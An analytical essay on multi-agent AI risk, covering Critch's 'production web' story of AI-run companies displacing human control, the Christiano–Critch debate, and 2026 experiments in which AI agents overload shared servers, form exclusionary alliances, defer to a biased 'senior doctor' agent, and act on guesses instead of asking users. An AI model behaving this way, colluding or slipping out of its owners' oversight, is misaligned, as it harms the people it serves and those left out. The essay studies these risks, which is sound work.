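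It was harder to predict which word would win. Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his", although single agents from all four had nearly the same preferences. Some groups settled on the word their members had initially liked less. The standard rule-based model, in which each agent has a fixed bias, can strengthen a preference but not reverse it. The simple model correctly predicted that large groups become predictable, but researchers had to measure how agents respond to their past meetings to predict the winning word. The agents also had no conflict of interest, so this game is an easy case for planners.

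Preferences can also make a group hard to move. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) added a bias h to the formula, replacing βm with β(m + h), and tested nine models on 100 pairs of real opinions. If β is 2, a majority for the opinion agents favor less can persist even when agents who see an evenly divided group choose the other opinion up to 74% of the time.

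In one run, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group switched sides and did not switch back. On another question, about renewable energy, the group returned to its original view even after the researchers added and removed 225 such agents. The formula predicted fairly well how many of these agents were needed to tip a group. As in the original experiment, the agents gained nothing by agreeing, so a planner with a stake in the answer might not have switched.

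### Direction, threshold, timing and path

Predictions about the direction of a collective outcome are safest when each planner's incentive stays the same whatever the others do. For example, users of an unmanaged commons will take too much, and adding users will make the loss worse. Such predictions are much less reliable when somebody can profit from them or a policy relies on them, as the government in Lucas's example found.

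Thresholds often still exist when the parts plan, but we may need to measure them again. The outbreak threshold stayed the same when people became careful, whereas the bank-run threshold moved with the insurance payment. A threshold measured among today's AI agents may also change with a new model or reward, so it is safer to assume that a tipping point exists than to rely on its exact position.

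The models' predictions of timing are even less reliable. Planners act on what they expect, so a bank run or an arms race can begin before any visible build-up, while caution can stretch an epidemic over years. A model fitted to gradual change among agents that follow fixed rules could miss both effects.

We should not expect to predict the exact path a population of planners will take. Even simple learners can behave chaotically in complicated games, and a planner who could foresee the path would often have a reason to act differently.

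## Does it follow that AI risk has to be studied at the level of the whole system?

Much of AI safety research tries to align individual systems, which means getting each one to do what the people it serves intend. But if groups of planners can produce outcomes that none of them aimed at, aligning each system separately may not be enough.

1. There will be many capable AI planners.
2. Their aims will differ.
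3. Their actions will affect one another.
4. They will not fully coordinate.
5. Outcomes will therefore depend on the structure of their interaction as well as on each system's aims.

### How well the premises hold up

Copies that share a goal count as one planner here, so only the number of separate goals matters. Rival owners already run AI agents against one another in markets, and there will probably be many more such agents. Whether they will plan strategically is less certain, since several models in the commons experiments behaved almost as if they followed a fixed rule. But the conclusion doesn't depend on planning, because Schelling's row of stars and zeros also produced a pattern that nobody had intended.

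AIs can have different aims even if alignment succeeds completely, because an AI that serves its owner faithfully inherits its owner's conflicts with others. The two farms would still pump heavily if each left the decision to a perfectly loyal AI.

But a partial overlap in aims can help a great deal. Suppose eleven AI systems manage the n-user commons for eleven owners, and each values a dollar earned by another owner at w times a dollar earned by its own. If a system uses x units and all eleven together use X, taking one more unit earns its owner 120 − X − x and costs the other owners X − x in total. The system stops when its owner's gain equals w times the others' loss, so in equilibrium each takes 120/(12 + 10w) units.

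| Weight on other owners (w) | Total use | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 1,875 |
| 0.25 | 91 | 2,637 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 3,289 |
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 |

Systems that valued other owners half as much as their own would secure 91% of the possible total. The design of individual systems therefore matters even in a textbook case of structural failure.

AI systems affect one another more in some tasks than in others. Two AI tutors with different pupils hardly interact, while two trading agents may spend most of their time responding to each other. Contracts and shared goals could greatly improve coordination among AI systems, but private information and conflict over how to divide the gains would probably keep it incomplete.

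More coordination is not always better. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Systems with compatible goals may fail to act together, systems with opposed goals may fight, and systems that cooperate well may do so at the expense of others.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it leaves open how much the structure matters and whether the damage could be catastrophic. An overused commons makes its users poorer without killing them, so a further argument is needed to show that ordinary competition could lead to the worst outcomes.

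### The production web

The best-known attempt is *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It imagines companies adopting software that automates management, while those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction, utilities and robotics, until together they can operate without anyone else. Each more or less maximises production in its own industry.

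For a while people receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

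Critch then retells the story with some of the details changed, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a second version, the banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the original the companies abandon them for digital currencies. Regulators in the second version demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

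Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when somebody interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because different participants can carry out the same step. A group walking to a restaurant has both properties. A member who wanders off will catch up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave it. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because a company that slows down loses business to a faster one, so reforming companies one at a time achieves little.

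In a shorter story, two countries deter each other by threatening all-out retaliation. In one version, computers retaliate automatically. In the other, people make the final decision, but they have public instructions to retaliate if the computers report an attack. A false alarm starts the same war in both versions.

The versions agree because Critch wrote them that way, so they illustrate the claim without testing it. One reviewer of the post objected that the stories assume companies nearly always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may rebel.

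The claim also leaves out what the users want, which affects total use of the commons. If we replaced any of the eleven users with another selfish user, total use would still be 110, but it would fall if we replaced all of them with users who cared about one another.

### Would loyal AIs have warned their owners?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, raised a similar objection in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that competition explains why a company would produce a great deal, but not why the proceeds would stop reaching its owners. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would tell the board where events were heading and ask for help changing course. If oxygen were running out, AI systems that served people would work as hard to secure oxygen as to build factories. On this view, Critch implicitly assumes that the AI systems are misaligned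 in the ordinary sense.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. At first the automated chief executive consults the board regularly, but this slows the company down, so the board members tell it to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, and they accept this because rival companies are doing the same. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but they never reach an agreement, so the owners lose control even though the automated executive has followed its instructions throughout.

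Christiano was not persuaded. To him, a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if we treat every harmful outcome as evidence of misalignment, nobody can test whether alignment prevents harm. Christiano avoids this problem by judging alignment by what a system is trying to do for its owners, and accepts that AI also poses other dangers.

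The rest of the dispute is about how much companies lose by looking after people. Christiano thinks they lose very little. Suppose a company spends some of its income on human needs and so grows by 4.8% a year while its rivals grow by 5%. By the time the rivals are 10,000 times their original size, the company still has about 69% of its original share of the economy. But a company that grew half as fast as its rivals would keep only 1%. Critch agrees that supporting people costs little in the long run, but expects companies that ignore human values to gain a larger advantage early on, when speed matters most. Neither had data on this. We could learn something by measuring how much business companies lose when people review their AI systems' decisions.

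The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Another commenter suggested that the story is plausible only if both alignment and coordination fail, and Critch agreed. The production web is therefore a reasonable argument that competition makes imperfect alignment more dangerous, but a poor argument that structure alone could destroy humanity.

Another commenter described a case in which no AI is disloyal. Military AI systems sincerely advise their leaders to commit to automatic retaliation because the systems overestimate their own skill at deterrence. The leaders trust the systems because they have performed well at other tasks. The reply was that an AI powerful enough to receive such authority should also be able to forecast the danger. That may be true of a very capable system, but leaders could hand over control to a less capable one.

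### If one system or one coalition wins

The argument no longer holds if one AI system becomes far more powerful than all the others, or one coalition absorbs them. Its aims, or those of the people who control it, would largely determine what happened. The structure of competition would matter much less, and the main task would be aligning that one system.

Whether one AI system will come to dominate is a matter of judgement. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. If rivals can copy advances quickly, several strong systems will probably remain. In a 2021 discussion, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures will gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out. Critch put the chance of a takeover by one dominant system at about 3% at most. Many researchers would have ranked such a takeover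 as the more likely of the two.

The participants also discussed a middle case in which a few governments hold most of the power. One commenter argued that the United States, its allies and China could force a slowdown if loyal AI advisers told them they were about to die. The commenter reasoned that these governments are few enough to negotiate and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons. Critch was less confident, partly because each step of the drift might be too small to prompt a meeting.

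Even if one system will eventually dominate, several developers may first race to build it, and the race could affect how carefully the winner builds it. If the dominant system consisted of many copies, they could still all try to use the same resource. Dominance would therefore remove what Hammond and colleagues call conflict more reliably than what they call miscoordination.

### Safeguards on single agents

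Making each of several systems safer may not protect the group. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for 15 kinds of group failure and concluded that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent them. They mostly tested safeguards written as prompt instructions, usually with three to ten runs per condition.

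In one experiment, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the total request X exceeded 20, every agent received its request multiplied by (20/X)². When all five ask for 4, each gets 4. If one agent asks for 8 instead, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. When all ask for 8, each gets 2. Asking for 8 is the best response whatever the others do, so this is a social dilemma.

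Huang and colleagues told some agents to put their own work first and others to put avoiding an overload first. They gave a third set both goals without ranking them. The second and third sets wasted less computing power than the first, but both still overloaded the server.

This looks like a safeguard that fails at the level of the group, but selfishness cannot explain all of it. Five agents that cared most about avoiding an overload could each have asked for 4. Perhaps they misjudged one another's requests, or the instruction only weakly influenced each agent. If the instruction's influence was weak, the experiment shows that a prompt failed to align the agents, not that aligned agents failed as a group.

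In another experiment, three reward-seeking agents had five rounds to divide up the three steps of a project. Without a clear warning that the project would fail unless they covered every step, the agents divided the work badly in three of six runs. With that warning in the prompt, only one of six runs failed. But when one or two of the steps paid very little, five of six runs failed despite the same warning. Paying more for those steps might have worked better than a stronger warning, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

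A medical example gave the clearest result. One agent in a chain of five recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines support, and the next, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. The last two agents normally chose the right treatment in all ten runs. When their prompts described the doctor as highly experienced, they chose the wrong one in all ten, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong.

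Good behaviour can also disappear when a model joins a group. Working alone, GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received ambiguous travel and trading requests. In a chain of agents, it never asked and instead booked trips or placed orders based on guesses. But the first agent in the chain received the user's message directly, just as the lone model had, and it didn't ask either. So its job description may have caused the failure without any influence from the other agents.

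Huang and colleagues also tried changing the rules. Three agents with clashing cultural norms had to plan a festival together. When a fourth agent only summarised their positions, one of three runs reached the threshold for agreement. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs did. This is encouraging, but the fourth agent also scored how well the others agreed, so it was assessing the success of its own mediation.

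Whether the last case counts as a failure depends on how failure is defined. Three agents each needed ten hours of computing, in a stage of six hours and a stage of four, but only 20 hours were affordable. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to help each other and both finished, while the third did not. Huang and colleagues count this as a monopoly, but 20 hours are only enough for two agents to finish. If the three had taken turns, their first stages would have used 18 hours, leaving too little time for anyone's second. The alliance was unfair to the third agent, but it got as much work done as the rules allowed. An $80 fee for moving another agent forward weakened the alliance, but the third agent still didn't get enough affordable hours to finish.

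### Does alignment add up?

Großmann claims that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily an aligned group. The paper draws on several studies from 2026. Shen and colleagues built organisations from models trained to follow the written principles for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that private conversations could still lead them to pursue conflicting goals. Bajaj and colleagues changed only the order in which agents interacted, and the group's decisions changed substantially. Großmann also cites the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues in which conformity led groups away from their members' own opinions.

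Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none established that the agents started out perfectly aligned. The studies are good evidence that today's safety training does not guarantee a well-behaved group, but we can't infer from them what would happen if the training worked properly.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They imagine an evening in San Francisco when booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full, although every system has worked as intended.

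Trivedi and colleagues blame developers' habit of training and testing AI systems on static data and benchmarks. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it, so the past becomes a poor guide, as with Lucas's inflation policy. This is a sound reason to distrust tests of a single system, but the restaurant story is invented, and cooperation among adapting systems could also improve with practice.

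The weakest evidence comes from *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026), in which AI agents drew on a shared canvas without any goal. Some agents came to attract more attention than others, especially after Auber had them predict the canvas and showed everyone who predicted best. Auber suggests that engineering individual agents is therefore not enough, but calls the work an exploration. A visible ranking would probably produce a hierarchy anyway, and the experiment showed no harm.

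We can settle part of the question without an experiment. If alignment means serving one's own owner, aligning each system does not guarantee a good outcome for the owners as a group, because eleven perfectly loyal systems reduce the earnings from the commons from 3,600 to 1,100. If it means serving all the owners equally, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, since no system can improve on the highest possible total by changing its own choice. Such systems might still get stuck in a worse equilibrium, as the firms that shared an old cable did. The harder problem is that owners disagree about what would be best for everyone, and few of them would choose a system that served their competitors as well as it served them.

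### Changing the agents, the rules, or both

Christiano would put most of the effort into the individual agents. If each system reliably served its owner, people would hear about approaching disasters in time, and the systems could help them negotiate. He also supports better coordination among people and institutions, but doubts that technical research on groups of AI agents is among the best ways to achieve it.

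Others focus on interactions between agents. Huang and colleagues recommend audits, protections against collusion, and rules that reward honest reporting. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test systems against other systems that adapt, and to design institutions along with the AI. Großmann wants monitoring to continue after release and the people who deploy agents to remain accountable for them.

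Critch recommends both that every agent have a strong preference against pushing people aside and that societies reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, but admits that nobody has worked out what that level is. Because so few safety researchers study bargaining among AI-run companies and countries, Critch would direct new researchers to that topic first.

The commons example suggests a more specific reason for doing both. Suppose one owner installs a system that gives each of the other ten owners a tenth of the weight it gives its own, while the others keep selfish systems. The considerate system would take nothing, because even its first unit would do as much weighted harm to the others as good to its owner. Its owner would earn nothing, compared with 100 from a selfish system, so owners have little reason to choose considerate systems unless a rule or an agreement covers everyone.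 A rule such as a fee on each unit can also work with selfish systems, as long as none of them tampers with the meter.
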